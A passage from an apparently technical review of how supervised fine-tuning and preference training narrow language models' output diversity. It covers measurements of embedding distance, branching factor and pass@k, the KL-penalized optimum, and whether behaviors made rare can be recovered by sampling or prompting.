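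The RL-Zero models kept 93% of their diversity, which shows that training can leave most of it in place, but they also improved much less. They solved between 50% and 61% of grade-school math problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. None of the automatic rewards applied to stories, and a judging model rated RL-Zero's stories above the base model's about half the time. It rated Think's and Instruct's stories above the base model's more than 97% of the time, although their stories were much more alike, and the Vendi score fell from 6.9 to 2.6.

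Temperature explains little of the loss of diversity. The base model's mean distance was 0.32 at the common temperature of 0.6 and 0.37 at its recommended settings, a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.7. The common setting therefore somewhat understates the base model's diversity, and the gap between base and tuned models may be a little wider than the table shows.

Sixteen samples per prompt are enough to estimate how much typical replies differ, but they will almost always miss a rare behavior, even when top-p sampling doesn't exclude it. If the behavior did appear, it would barely change the score. One unrelated reply among fifteen identical ones raises the mean distance for that prompt from 0 to 0.125, which adds only 0.00025 to the task's score when averaged over 500 prompts. A model that threatened one user in 8,000 would therefore have almost the same diversity score as one that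 never threatened anybody.

### Fewer errors or fewer good answers

Losing some of this diversity is an improvement. There are usually many more ways to get a problem wrong than right, so a model that makes fewer mistakes will give less varied answers even if its correct answers are as varied as before.

Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks that a program can grade to separate the removal of errors from narrowing among correct answers. They measured embedding distance twice, once over all 16 replies and once over only the correct ones. If tuning had only removed errors, the first measurement would fall and the second would stay the same, so any drop in the second means the correct answers became more alike.

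On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit, they found that 83% of the lost diversity was among correct replies. The share was between 57% and 64% on the three mathematics tasks, and on the two sets of programming problems it was 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval. So almost all of the diversity lost on HumanEval was among incorrect programs, while most of the diversity lost on IFEval was among acceptable replies.

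These percentages are rough. If we divide the study's average drops for the final Think model, narrowing accounts for about 95% of the loss on IFEval, 70% on mathematics and 65% on MBPP. The tasks come in the same order, but the MBPP figure is well above 38%. The comparison also leaves out any problem where a model got fewer than two correct answers, because measuring distance takes at least two. The base model fails more often, so its correct answers come from a smaller and presumably easier set of problems.

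Correct answers varied little even before tuning, at least in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the base model's correct solutions had a Vendi score of 1.7, and Think's had 1.3. The loss still made it less useful to sample 16 solutions and take the most frequent answer, a common way to improve accuracy. Doing so raised the base model's GSM8K score by 24 percentage points and Think's by 0.4, because Think's 16 solutions were nearly always the same.

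The study also recorded how often a model got at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. This measures whether one kind of behavior, answering correctly, appears among the model's sampled outputs, and it can be compared with the diversity scores for the same models and prompts.

| Task | Diversity kept by Think | Base model: solved at least once in 16 | Think: solved at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
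| HumanEval (programming) | 28% | 14.0% | 95.7% |
| MBPP (programming) | 31% | 54.0% | 58.0% |
| CRUXEval (predicting a program's output) | 38% | 61.0% | 65.5% |
| MATH-Algebra | 43% | 75.6% | 78.8% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 56% | 74.1% | 91.7% |
| MATH-Geometry | 62% | 50.3% | 59.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 21% | 28.5% | 19.3% |

Less diversity does not always mean that a model can solve fewer problems. On the first six tasks, Think had 38% to 72% less diversity than the base model but solved more problems within 16 attempts. On GSM8K, all the models solved between 94% and 97% of the problems, although Think kept only 30% of the base model's diversity.

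TruthfulQA is the exception. Its questions invite false answers that many people believe. Think converged on one answer per question, and the true answer was missing from all sixteen samples more often than before. This is a loss of empirical support at sixteen samples, but it doesn't show whether the probability of the true answer dropped to one in 50 or to one in a billion.

The jump on HumanEval is partly an artifact. About a fifth of the benchmark's text also appears in Think's supervised training data. The base model's 14% is probably also low partly because some answers were in the wrong format, since it solves 54% of MBPP and so can evidently program. Still, greater accuracy doesn't always reduce diversity. One RL-Zero model scored 66.5% on its first attempt at HumanEval, compared with 1.6% for the base model, and its mean embedding distance was slightly higher than the base model's.

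### Supervised fine-tuning or DPO

Researchers disagree about which stage of tuning reduces diversity the most. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Mind the Gap* that it is DPO. They studied stories based on 53 premises from a Reddit writing forum, each of which had received at least 50 human stories. They compared base and tuned versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and examined two of these, OLMo and OLMo 2, at each stage of fine-tuning.

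A base model prompted for a story may repeat itself or produce something that isn't a story. The team therefore started every story with the first 20 tokens of a human-written one, using 50 different openings per premise for both base and tuned models. The different openings make the stories more varied, so the experiment may well understate how similar a tuned model's stories are when it writes without a supplied opening.

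Tuning reduced diversity in all five models and on every per-premise measure, which covered both wording and meaning. Formatting the request as a chat usually reduced it further. A tuned model's diversity score for the same request therefore depends on how the request is formatted.

One of their measures, recall, comes closer to support than the others. It estimates the share of human stories that lie in the region covered by the model's stories. Each story is a point in the embedding space, and the region consists of spheres drawn around the model's stories, each reaching that story's third-nearest neighbor. A human story counts as covered if it falls inside any sphere. Precision is the share of the model's stories that lie in the region covered by human stories. After tuning, recall fell and precision rose, which means that the model's stories more often resembled human stories but resembled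 fewer of them.

Recall can drop even if tuning has removed no kind of human story from the model's support, because the spheres depend on which stories happened to be in the sample. If most of the model's stories fall in one crowded area, their neighbors are close, so the spheres are small and recall drops. A story far from that area may still have a probability of one in 10,000.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, also measured OLMo 2 on story writing but got a different result. In the 7-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for supervised fine-tuning. They also tested another project's openly released models, where supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. Either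 DPO or PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, then reduced it to 2.17.

The two studies disagree about OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters on much the same task. They differ in what they measured, how they prompted, and how much of the distribution they sampled. Peeperkorn and colleagues compared finished stories with each other, while Yang and colleagues measured the model's uncertainty from token to token. Both could be right if supervised fine-tuning mostly narrows how a story is worded and DPO mostly narrows what it is about, but neither study tests this. The Olmo 3 results complicate the comparison further, since on stories Think and Instruct each lost about half their diversity in supervised fine-tuning and less than a tenth in DPO.

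Preference training sometimes reduces diversity more than supervised fine-tuning does, and sometimes less. Karouzos and colleagues explain DPO's small effect on Think by pointing out that a stage can only remove diversity that earlier stages have left. The type of preference training also matters. Among the models Yang and colleagues tested, a variant of DPO that repeatedly collects new preferences about the model's latest outputs preserved more of the branching factor than ordinary DPO did. For the ceiling argument, it matters which stage caused the narrowing, mainly because supervised fine-tuning imitates demonstrators and DPO mostly does not. If DPO caused it, it would be odd to describe the narrower model as a closer imitation of the people who wrote its demonstrations.

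### How many ways a reply can continue

The branching factor gives more detail because researchers can calculate it at each point in a reply. When replies were long, Yang and colleagues sampled them, took the negative logarithm of each reply's probability, divided it by the reply's length, and averaged the results. Chance fluctuations between tokens nearly cancel out in a long enough reply, so this gives almost the same figure as the full calculation, which uses the probabilities of every possible token.

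The experiments compared base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on five tasks, with 50 samples per prompt, a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. The tasks ranged from exam questions to news articles, and one used a string of random characters as the prompt. The base models' branching factors were typically two to five times those of the tuned models. Tuning affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation, or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

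The gap was widest at the start of a reply, where the branching factor could be about 12 in a base model and 1.2 in a tuned one. If those values held for ten tokens, the base model would have the equivalent of about 62 billion equally likely openings, and the tuned model would have about six. This is consistent with how many chatbot replies begin with the same few words.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the settings. At a lower temperature of 0.6, on science and mathematics questions from the MMLU exam set, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters had a branching factor of 1.31 before tuning and 1.28 after. A base model at low temperature already has few likely continuations on exam questions, so there is less diversity for tuning to remove.

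A lower branching factor also makes a model less sensitive to its sampling settings. Switching from a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9 to untruncated sampling at a temperature of 1.0 reduced the base model's accuracy on those questions from 78.0% to 63.5%. The tuned model's accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. Raising a tuned model's temperature may therefore add less variety to its replies than a user hopes.

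Tuning does not cause all of the narrowing. Base models also become more predictable as a reply gets longer, because each new token gives them more text to continue from. This happened even after prompts of random characters. To test the explanation, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's own reply with random tokens and let it continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model wrote more text of its own. Tuned models showed the same pattern with lower branching factors.

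Like the other measures, the branching factor gives little information about rare outputs. The team's entropy estimate kept rising as they increased the number of samples from 4 to 64, because small samples missed many unlikely replies. They advise treating their branching factors as lower bounds, though they expect the ratios between base and tuned models to be more reliable.

The branching factor can also disagree with measures that compare finished replies. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that chooses evenly between two near-synonyms and continues in nearly the same way after either one. Its branching factor at that step is 2, but a reader would barely notice the difference. In their opposite example, a model picks one token 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, and the rare token leads to a very different reply. The branching factor at that step is only about 1.06.

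They describe this second model as having high diversity across samples, which seems to overstate it. Only about 2% of pairs of replies would contain one of each kind, so the mean pairwise distance would also be low, and a set of 16 samples would miss the rare reply 85% of the time. If the rare reply were dangerous, a low branching factor and a low pairwise distance would both be falsely reassuring.

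### Paths that the base model already had

Yang and colleagues suggest why tuning can concentrate a model's probabilities so sharply. They hypothesize that the base model already contains narrow, predictable ways of continuing a text, and that tuning steers it onto them by making certain opening words likely. A reply that begins with "Sure" tends to continue like an assistant's reply, and the base model was trained on enough helpful replies to predict the rest. If they are right, tuning mostly selects from the model's existing behavior rather than rebuilding it.

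An experiment called nudging tested the idea. The 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3 wrote most of each reply. Whenever its most likely next token had a low probability, a tuned model with 8 billion parameters supplied one word, and the large model continued. These words mostly came near the start of the reply. After a few of them, the large model's branching factor dropped quickly on general requests and more slowly on exam questions. Since nobody had tuned the large model, its narrow continuations must have come from pretraining.

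The result fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it. The small model took over where the large one's predictions were uncertain, which may account for part of the drop in measured uncertainty. A few stylistic words could also make a base model more predictable without making it do everything a tuned model does.

Even if the hypothesis is right and the tuned model's usual replies all came from the base model, the ceiling argument depends on what happened to the base model's other replies. They could still be easy to elicit from the tuned model, or tuning could have made them so unlikely that no ordinary prompt produces them. Measurements of the base model can't show which is true.

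### More varied wording, fewer answers

A model's wording can become more varied while its content becomes less varied. In the Olmo 3 experiments, Karouzos and colleagues counted how many different words and short phrases appeared across the 16 replies, with a correction for length. On stories, this score rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while the mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, indicating that the stories were much more alike in content.

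Another measure used a classifier to check whether pairs of replies implied or contradicted each other. On this measure, Think's stories were nearly as diverse as the base model's (1.12 compared with 1.16). So tuning made Think's stories more varied in vocabulary, slightly less varied in their factual claims, and much less varied in overall meaning. Measuring vocabulary alone would therefore show that tuning increased diversity.

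Wu and colleagues found a similar split between single steps and final answers when they measured two kinds of entropy in a reasoning model before and after ProRL, a prolonged course of reinforcement learning. Token entropy is the model's average uncertainty about its next token. Answer entropy is how much its final answers vary across repeated attempts at the same problem, regardless of the working.

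After ProRL, token entropy had risen from 0.44 to 0.52, but answer entropy had fallen from 1.30 to 0.66. If those figures use natural logarithms, the fall in answer entropy is equivalent to going from 3.7 equally likely answers per problem to 1.9. The model's final answers varied less even though its token choices varied more, possibly because it had learned new ways to reach a smaller set of answers.

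A model that always answers 42 but words its working differently each time can have high token entropy and an answer entropy of zero. A developer who monitors only token entropy could therefore miss a large loss of variety in the answers. Answer entropy would reveal the loss, but a fall from 1.30 to 0.66 would not show whether the missing answers now have a probability of one in a thousand or zero.

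## How fine-tuning makes a behavior rarer without making it impossible

The mathematics of training gives us some idea of how rare a missing behavior has become. Each training method changes probabilities by a rule we can write down, so we can work out how strongly it lowers the probability of a behavior and when it stops doing so.

### Supervised fine-tuning

When a demonstration pairs prompt x with reply y, supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model to reduce −log P(y | x), the cross-entropy loss. This loss depends only on the probability of the demonstrated reply. Insults, threats and other outputs that the demonstrators left out become less likely only because all the probabilities have to add up to 1.

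If the demonstration's next token is y, a small training step acts on the raw score of each token i in proportion to

(1 if i is y, otherwise 0) − P(i)

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) analyzes reinforcement learning using the same expression. The demonstrated token's score rises, and every other token's score falls in proportion to its own probability. The score of a token with a probability of 10% therefore falls 100,000 times as much as that of a token with a probability of one in a million.

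Suppose only two tokens are possible, one polite and one rude, and the demonstrations always use the polite one. The rude token starts at a probability of 10%, and each step changes the scores by exactly the amounts above. The rude token's probability falls to 1% after roughly 50 steps, to 0.1% after another 450, and to one in a million after about half a million. Each tenfold reduction takes about ten times as many steps as the last. In a real network, changing a parameter to suit one passage also changes the scores in many others, so the probability of a rare behavior may fall faster than this, or even rise.

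Eliminating a behavior that is already rare barely lowers the loss. If a model matches its demonstrators perfectly except that it insults the user with probability p, its average loss exceeds the minimum by −log(1 − p). This excess is 0.105 when p is 10%, but only about 0.000001 when p is one in a million.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes supervised training as minimizing KL(demonstrations‖model). In this direction, the divergence is infinite if the model drops a demonstrated behavior altogether, but only the −log(1 − p) above if it adds one that the demonstrators never showed. Supervised fine-tuning therefore penalizes omissions far more heavily than additions. The ceiling argument requires the opposite, because it depends on the model not adding anything its demonstrators would never do.

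### The formula for preference training

Reinforcement learning can act against a behavior directly, because a reward model can give it a low score. With a KL penalty, the quantity to maximize for each prompt is

J(P) = (average of r(x, y) over replies from P) − β · KL(P‖P_ref)

As before, P_ref is the reference model and β is the price of moving away from it. The distribution that maximizes J is the one behind DPO:

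P_best(y | x) = P_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Taking the logarithm of both sides and solving for the reward gives

r = β · (log P_best − log P_ref + log Z)

If we substitute this for r in J, the P_ref terms cancel, which leaves

J(P) = β · log Z − β · KL(P‖P_best)

Z doesn't depend on P, so J is highest when the remaining divergence is zero, which happens only at P = P_best.

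Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, in which the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and P_best is the posterior. A smaller β makes the same reward count as stronger evidence. No finite amount of evidence can reduce a positive prior probability to zero. The same holds here because the exponential of a finite number is positive, so P_best gives zero probability to exactly the replies that had zero probability under P_ref.

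*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) infers from this that a model trained with such a penalty "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". This is correct if "support" means the set of replies with nonzero probability, but a model can put nearly all its probability on one reply without reducing the probability of any other to zero.

Suppose every reply that contains an insult scores d lower than every other reply. The formula then multiplies the odds of an insult by exp(−d/β). If 10% of the reference model's replies contain an insult, the odds start at 1 to 9. With d = 1 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is exp(−10), or about 0.000045, and the probability of an insult falls to about 5 in a million. If d is 10 instead, the multiplier is exp(−100), and the odds fall to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵.

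| d / β | Probability of an insult, starting from 10% | Insults in a billion replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 39 million |
| 5 | 0.075% | 750,000 |
| 10 | 5 in a million | 5,000 |
| 20 | 2 in 10 billion | 0.2 |
| 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | effectively none |

For a company that sends a billion replies a week, a d/β of 10 means thousands of complaints a week, and a d/β of 20 means about one a month. At a d/β of 100, the behavior is removed for every practical purpose. If a billion people had each received a billion replies a second since the Big Bang, the chance that even one reply contained an insult would be about two in a billion. The theorem only establishes which outputs have nonzero probability. Whether anyone will ever see the behavior depends on the size of the reward gap relative to β.

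The calculation also assumes that the reward model gives every insult a low score. In general, a behavior's weight depends on the average of exp(r/β) over all the outputs that exhibit it, so a few high-scoring outputs can account for most of that weight. Suppose the reward model scores one insult in a thousand like a courteous reply, perhaps because the insult is sarcastic. Even if d/β is 100 for the other insults, the overall probability of an insult falls only to about one in 9,000, and practically all the remaining insults are sarcastic.

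The formula does not always narrow a model's outputs. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a model gives the right answer 10% of the time and the wrong one 90% of the time, and the reward multiplies the odds of the right answer by nine. The probabilities become 50% each, so entropy rises. If both start at 50%, the same reward changes them to 90% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one, and entropy falls.

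A developer could also aim for a probability of exactly zero. Korbak and colleagues describe a target distribution that gives zero probability to any text containing a curse word and leaves the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged. An ordinary softmax with finite scores can only approximate this target. A filter reproduces it exactly by discarding any reply that contains a curse word and drawing another, but only while it is switched on.

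### Where training departs from the formula

Real training runs usually stop before they reach their end point, P_best. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the Bayesian reading holds as training converges, and that in practice using an explicit KL penalty often differs little from stopping the run once the KL divergence reaches a chosen limit.

A real run is likely to differ most from the formula on rare behaviors. Reinforcement learning uses replies that the model produces during training. If a run samples 100,000 replies, a behavior with a probability of one in a million has about a 10% chance of appearing, so the reward model will probably never score an example of it. Direct penalties therefore can't push a behavior's probability down to 10⁻⁴⁵. It could fall that low only as a side effect of changes to other outputs.

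Some recent recipes, including the last stage of Olmo 3's training, leave out the KL penalty. Korbak and colleagues show that the optimum then puts all the probability on the reply with the highest reward, or divides it among several that tie. A network with finite output scores can push the probability of every other reply toward zero but can't reach it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure to collapse comes from maximizing average reward. A KL penalty only opposes that pressure, and developers have to tune it carefully.

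Even without a penalty, the reward determines which behaviors training discourages. If a program checks only whether a mathematical answer is right, a correct solution scores the same whether it is rude or polite. A model that maximizes the reward can therefore produce both, and nothing in the reward makes rudeness rarer.

Another variation keeps the penalty but updates the reference model, as ProRL does periodically. If each round reached its optimum and the next started from the result, the multipliers would compound. With a d/β of 10, the insult in the earlier example would fall from 10% to 5 in a million after one round and to about 2 in 10 billion after two. A penalty that looks mild in any one round can therefore allow a very large change over the whole run.

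Models sometimes stop solving certain problems after training, which suggests that real training departs from the formula. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct reply by the same factor, which is at least 1. Wu and colleagues prove that the expected pass@k therefore can't fall for any number of attempts. But on a set of problems about power functions, the model before ProRL solved 47% at the first attempt and all of them within 32 attempts. After ProRL, it solved 62% at the first attempt but stayed at 90% from 8 attempts to 1,024. Some correct answers had evidently become much rarer, although the training rewarded correctness. The tests used a top-p of 0.95, so truncation may account for some of the missing answers.

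The formula also applies to each prompt separately, while training covers only a limited set of prompts. In the objective that Tomihari analyzes, both the reward and the KL penalty are averages over the training prompts, so neither directly constrains what the model does on other prompts. Training still affects those prompts, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. How much an update on one context affects another depends partly on how similarly the network represents the two, which Tomihari measures by the cosine between their internal vectors. The average cosine was 0.61 in Pythia (2.8 billion parameters) and 0.66 in Qwen2.5 (3 billion), and the lowest values were 0.25 and 0.04, respectively.

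Training that makes insults rarer on common requests will therefore probably make them rarer on similar requests, but it may have little effect on unusual ones. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is so unlike the training prompts that the model still responds to it with an insult 10% of the time, as it did before training. Such prompts would add 10 in a million to the average insult rate over all prompts, which is twice the 5 in a million that the formula gave for a d/β of 10. Most of the remaining insults would then come from prompts unlike any the developer trained on.

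### Which outputs gain the probability

When a behavior becomes rarer, the probability it loses shifts to other replies. In the formula, all the better-scoring replies gain probability in proportion to what they already had, so two replies with equal rewards keep the same ratio of probabilities. Individual training steps don't preserve that ratio.

Suppose a model can begin its reply with "Thanks" (60%), "Hello" (30%) or an insult (10%). It samples the insult and receives a negative reward. The training step reverses the signs in the expression for supervised fine-tuning, so the insult's score falls by 0.9 while the scores of "Thanks" and "Hello" rise by 0.6 and 0.3. The new probabilities are about 71%, 26% and 3%. "Hello" has become less likely, even though it received no negative reward, because the score of "Thanks" rose more. The formula would have kept "Thanks" exactly twice as likely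 as "Hello".

Positive rewards also tend to favor outputs that are already common, since the model samples those most often. Tomihari proves that when a network's representations of all contexts point in broadly similar directions, part of each rewarded update raises the sampled token more than any other token in every context. In an experiment with Pythia, the entropy of a reply's first token fell throughout reinforcement learning. It averaged 1.5 after one round of training on the higher-reward part of the data and 2.4 after training on the lower-reward part, although it varied widely between prompts.

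Reinforcement learning also improved the best of N sampled replies, but by less as N grew. This suggests that part of the improvement came from the model giving more often the kind of reply it could already produce given enough samples. The experiment used one small model, with rewards from another model, so the size of the effect may differ in other setups.

### How models settle on a "random" number

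Requests for random answers are useful for tracking probability because the possible answers are few and none is better than another. In 2026, several teams used such requests to compare models before and after fine-tuning.

Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, tested OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, another openly released model, at each stage of tuning. They gave each model 15 tasks, such as choosing a digit or rolling a die, and started each reply with one of 100 openings, from "According to my calculations, the number is" to "Yeet! The number is literally". They collected 2,000 valid answers for each opening.

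The base models' most common answers varied greatly with the opening. After supervised fine-tuning, nearly every opening led to the same distribution of answers, which closely resembled the base model's distribution for one particular opening. DPO and reinforcement learning then mostly concentrated probability on the most common answers in that distribution. The share of those answers rose to about 1.4 times its base-model level in OLMo 2 and 1.3 times in Tulu 3. The expected concentration did not occur for numbers from 1 to 500.

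Samanta and colleagues compare this to a liquid crystallizing around a seed. However, they identified the seed by searching the 100 base distributions for the closest match to the tuned model, which makes a good match more likely. They also say that later stages do not add to the set of answers established by supervised fine-tuning. Their experiment can't show this for rare answers, because they sampled at a top-p of 0.95 and defined the main answers as those that cover 90% of the seed's probability.

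In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated the probability that a model would write each number in a range, in its usual spellings, and then stop, rather than sampling answers. Tuning spread the probability less evenly across the numbers in all 15 pairs of base and tuned models that gave usable answers.

Among the numbers from 1 to 30, the base version of Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters gave 17 a probability of about 3%, slightly below an even share. The tuned version gave it 99.96%, which left 0.04% for the other 29 numbers combined. In Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, 17 was the most likely number before tuning, at 17.8%. After tuning, it fell to about 0.03%, while 15 rose to 99.3%.

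The ends of the range, 1 and 30, became rarer still. In a typical base model, each had about a third of the average probability of the numbers between them. In a typical tuned model, each had less than a ten-thousandth of that average, or at most about 4 in a million.

Ansari also checked how much of the narrowing came from the sampling program. At a temperature of 1.0, adding a top-p of 0.95 typically moved only about 3.5% of the probability, so most of the narrowing was in the models. Truncation did, however, reduce the probability of some numbers to exactly zero. At a temperature of 0.7, one small Qwen model could give any of the 30 numbers without truncation. With a top-p of 0.95, it could give only 5 on one computer and 11 on another, because tiny rounding differences determined which numbers were kept.

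Ansari concludes that you can't predict from the base model which number the tuned model will favor, which seems to contradict Samanta and colleagues. But Ansari gave each base model a single prompt containing two worked examples, while Samanta and colleagues searched 100 openings for a match. A favorite that looks new when the base model is tested with one prompt may already have been common with another. Neither study identifies which training examples caused the change.

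Further fine-tuning can also narrow a model's outputs more. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to choose among a few options with stated probabilities and measured how far the answers were from those probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. For OLMo 2, the average distance was 0.24 in the base model, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning.

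Applying 125% of the parameter change from supervised fine-tuning to the base model raised the distance to 0.41, from 0.32 at 100%. The supervised model had therefore not reached a limit, though extending the change in a straight line is not the same as training for longer.

Jang and colleagues ran most of their other tests on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They asked it 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls, so ruling out the most common answer mostly produced a new one instead of an even spread.

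When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 calls. On some of these tasks, the gap between the two highest raw scores was more than 14, which makes the second option over a million times less likely than the first. Even at a temperature of 2, the highest that OpenAI's interface allows, a gap of 14 would give the second option a chance of about one in 1,100. But when they asked the same model to write out the probabilities in a single reply, its average distance from the target was 0.03. The model still had information about the less likely option, although its direct answers almost never showed it.

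Further training can reverse some of this narrowing. *Sample What You Say* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on prompts that specified a probability distribution, models sampled more accurately, even from kinds of distribution that were not in the training data.

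## Whether behaviors that tuning made rare can be brought back

A behavior that has stopped appearing in a tuned model's outputs may come back if someone draws more samples, changes the prompt or trains the model again. The effort this takes is a rough measure of what tuning did. If changing one sentence of the prompt restores the behavior, tuning mainly changed when the model produces it. If restoring it takes as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it, tuning removed it for most purposes, even though its probability never reached zero.

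### Drawing more samples

Wu and colleagues counted the correct answers that models gained and lost through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They gave each model the same questions before and after training, and sampled both versions up to thousands of times. In the table, a success is "kept" if both versions answered the question correctly at least once, "gained" if only the later version did, and "lost" if only the earlier version did.

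| Model after training | Kept | Gained | Lost | Share of earlier successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 6.8% |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 2.0% |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 3.1% |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 0.9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 12.0% |

Most models got 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at each math question and 1,024 or 2,048 at each of the others. OLMo 2 was tested only on math questions, with 256 attempts at each, so its percentages aren't comparable with the other models'. The earlier versions had already been trained beyond the base model. ProRL, for example, started from a small Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek R1's reasoning.

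Training kept more than 93% of the earlier successes in every model except OLMo 2. Losses outnumbered gains in all six models, which Wu and colleagues describe as an "invisible leash". ProRL's gap is far too wide to be chance, but some of the others could be. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a gap as wide as Phi-4's would arise about a third of the time, and one as wide as OLMo 2's about one time in seven.

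The totals don't show how much more often the model solved problems it could already solve before training. In one task, the model must color the points of a network so that no two connected points share a color. On the hard version, ProRL's starting model solved 12% of the problems at the first attempt, 46% within 8 attempts and 90% within 256. After training, it solved 96% at the first attempt. Both versions solved every problem within 2,048 attempts, so training had turned rare successes into common ones.

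On networks of 20 points, the starting model solved none of the problems at the first attempt, 41% within 1,024 attempts and 90% within 4,096. The ProRL model solved 88% at the first attempt and all of them within eight. Stopping at 1,024 attempts would have made it look as if reinforcement learning had added a large new ability.

Leg counting showed the opposite result. ProRL solved 28% of these problems on the first attempt, compared with 4% for its starting model. But ProRL reached 30% with two attempts and was still at 30% with 1,024, when the starting model reached 40%. Correct answers are whole numbers, and the starting model's answers were generally more varied, so some of the solutions ProRL lost may have been lucky guesses.

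The same doubt applies to factual questions. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the starting model answered 101 questions correctly within 2,048 attempts. An earlier version of ProRL lost 26 of those and gained three others. Training may have made the 26 facts inaccessible, or the starting model may have guessed some of them.

"Lost" here means only that no correct answer appeared in the stated number of attempts. Even after 8,192 failures, the 95% upper limit on a question's success rate is about one in 2,700. If the starting model first solved a question between its 512th and 1,024th attempts, its success rate was probably around one in a thousand, and a modest drop would be enough to make the question count as lost. On puzzles about family relationships, ProRL had solved 86% by the second attempt, still 86% by the 512th, and 88% by the 1,024th. A test that stopped at 512 attempts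 would have counted that extra success as lost.

Drawing more samples can't recover solutions that truncation excludes. Wu and colleagues sampled with a top-p of 0.95 and did not report repeating the test without that truncation.

They did check whether the models gave less probability to correct reasoning on the lost questions. They calculated the perplexity of solutions written by DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 under both versions of the model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so a higher value means less likely text. For Claude's solutions to the lost questions from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, perplexity rose from 1.70 to 2.12. Over 1,000 tokens, that difference makes a solution about 10⁹⁶ times less likely, but this ratio applies only to that exact wording of the solution.

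Losses can also reverse during training. Wu and colleagues tested a small DeepSeek model every 30 steps of DAPO, another method of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, using 256 samples per question. The model lost one 2024 AIME problem at steps 30 and 60, but at step 90 it again solved every problem it had solved at the start. Chance may explain a change that small. On a set of olympiad problems, however, the number of lost problems grew from 22 at step 30 to 61 at step 300, while the number of newly solved problems fell from 13 to 5.

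Supervised fine-tuning did better by this measure. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same collection of math problems with supervised fine-tuning and with DAPO, a reinforcement learning method. Over six benchmarks and 256 attempts per question, supervised fine-tuning gained 51 more questions than it lost, while DAPO lost 64 more than it gained. DAPO was usually ahead when the models had only a few attempts. On MATH500, it solved 85.0% at the first attempt and 95.2% within 256, compared with 78.2% and 99.0% for supervised fine-tuning. This is evidence against the argument that imitating selected demonstrations shrinks what a model can do, since the model could solve more questions after imitation than before. A likely reason is that supervised fine-tuning can show the model solutions it would rarely or never have found itself, whereas reinforcement learning uses only the model's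 own attempts.

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, offer one explanation for the losses. They compared the answers a model produced over the whole course of reinforcement learning with the same number of samples from the model before this training. The model in training solved questions faster at first but had solved fewer by the end. Its answers also became less varied on questions it had not solved. Their method gives no reward signal on a question when all the model's answers are wrong, so this narrowing came from training on other questions. Concentrating on the right answers to the problems it could solve made the model try fewer answers on the rest.

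Drawing more samples takes a lot of compute and requires a way to recognize the right one. ProRL's starting model averaged about 10,000 tokens per response on the math benchmarks, so 2,048 attempts at one question would take about 20 million tokens at that length. A program can recognize the right sample when the task is graph coloring, but it can't reliably do so when the task is to find the one brilliant short story among 2,048.

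All of these experiments rewarded correct answers, the same behavior whose disappearance they measured. RLHF often gives low scores to behavior that developers don't want, so the results apply to it only by analogy. They show that a behavior can be absent from a small sample and common in a larger one, but not how many samples it would take to see a penalized behavior, such as an insult, again.

### Context as evidence

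Changing the prompt can be much cheaper than drawing thousands of samples. To see why, suppose a tuned model writes English in one of two styles, fluent or beginner's, and that it uses the beginner's style in only one reply in 10,000. Bayes' rule gives the odds of each style once some of the text is already in place:

odds(beginner | context) = odds(beginner) × P(context | beginner) / P(context | fluent)

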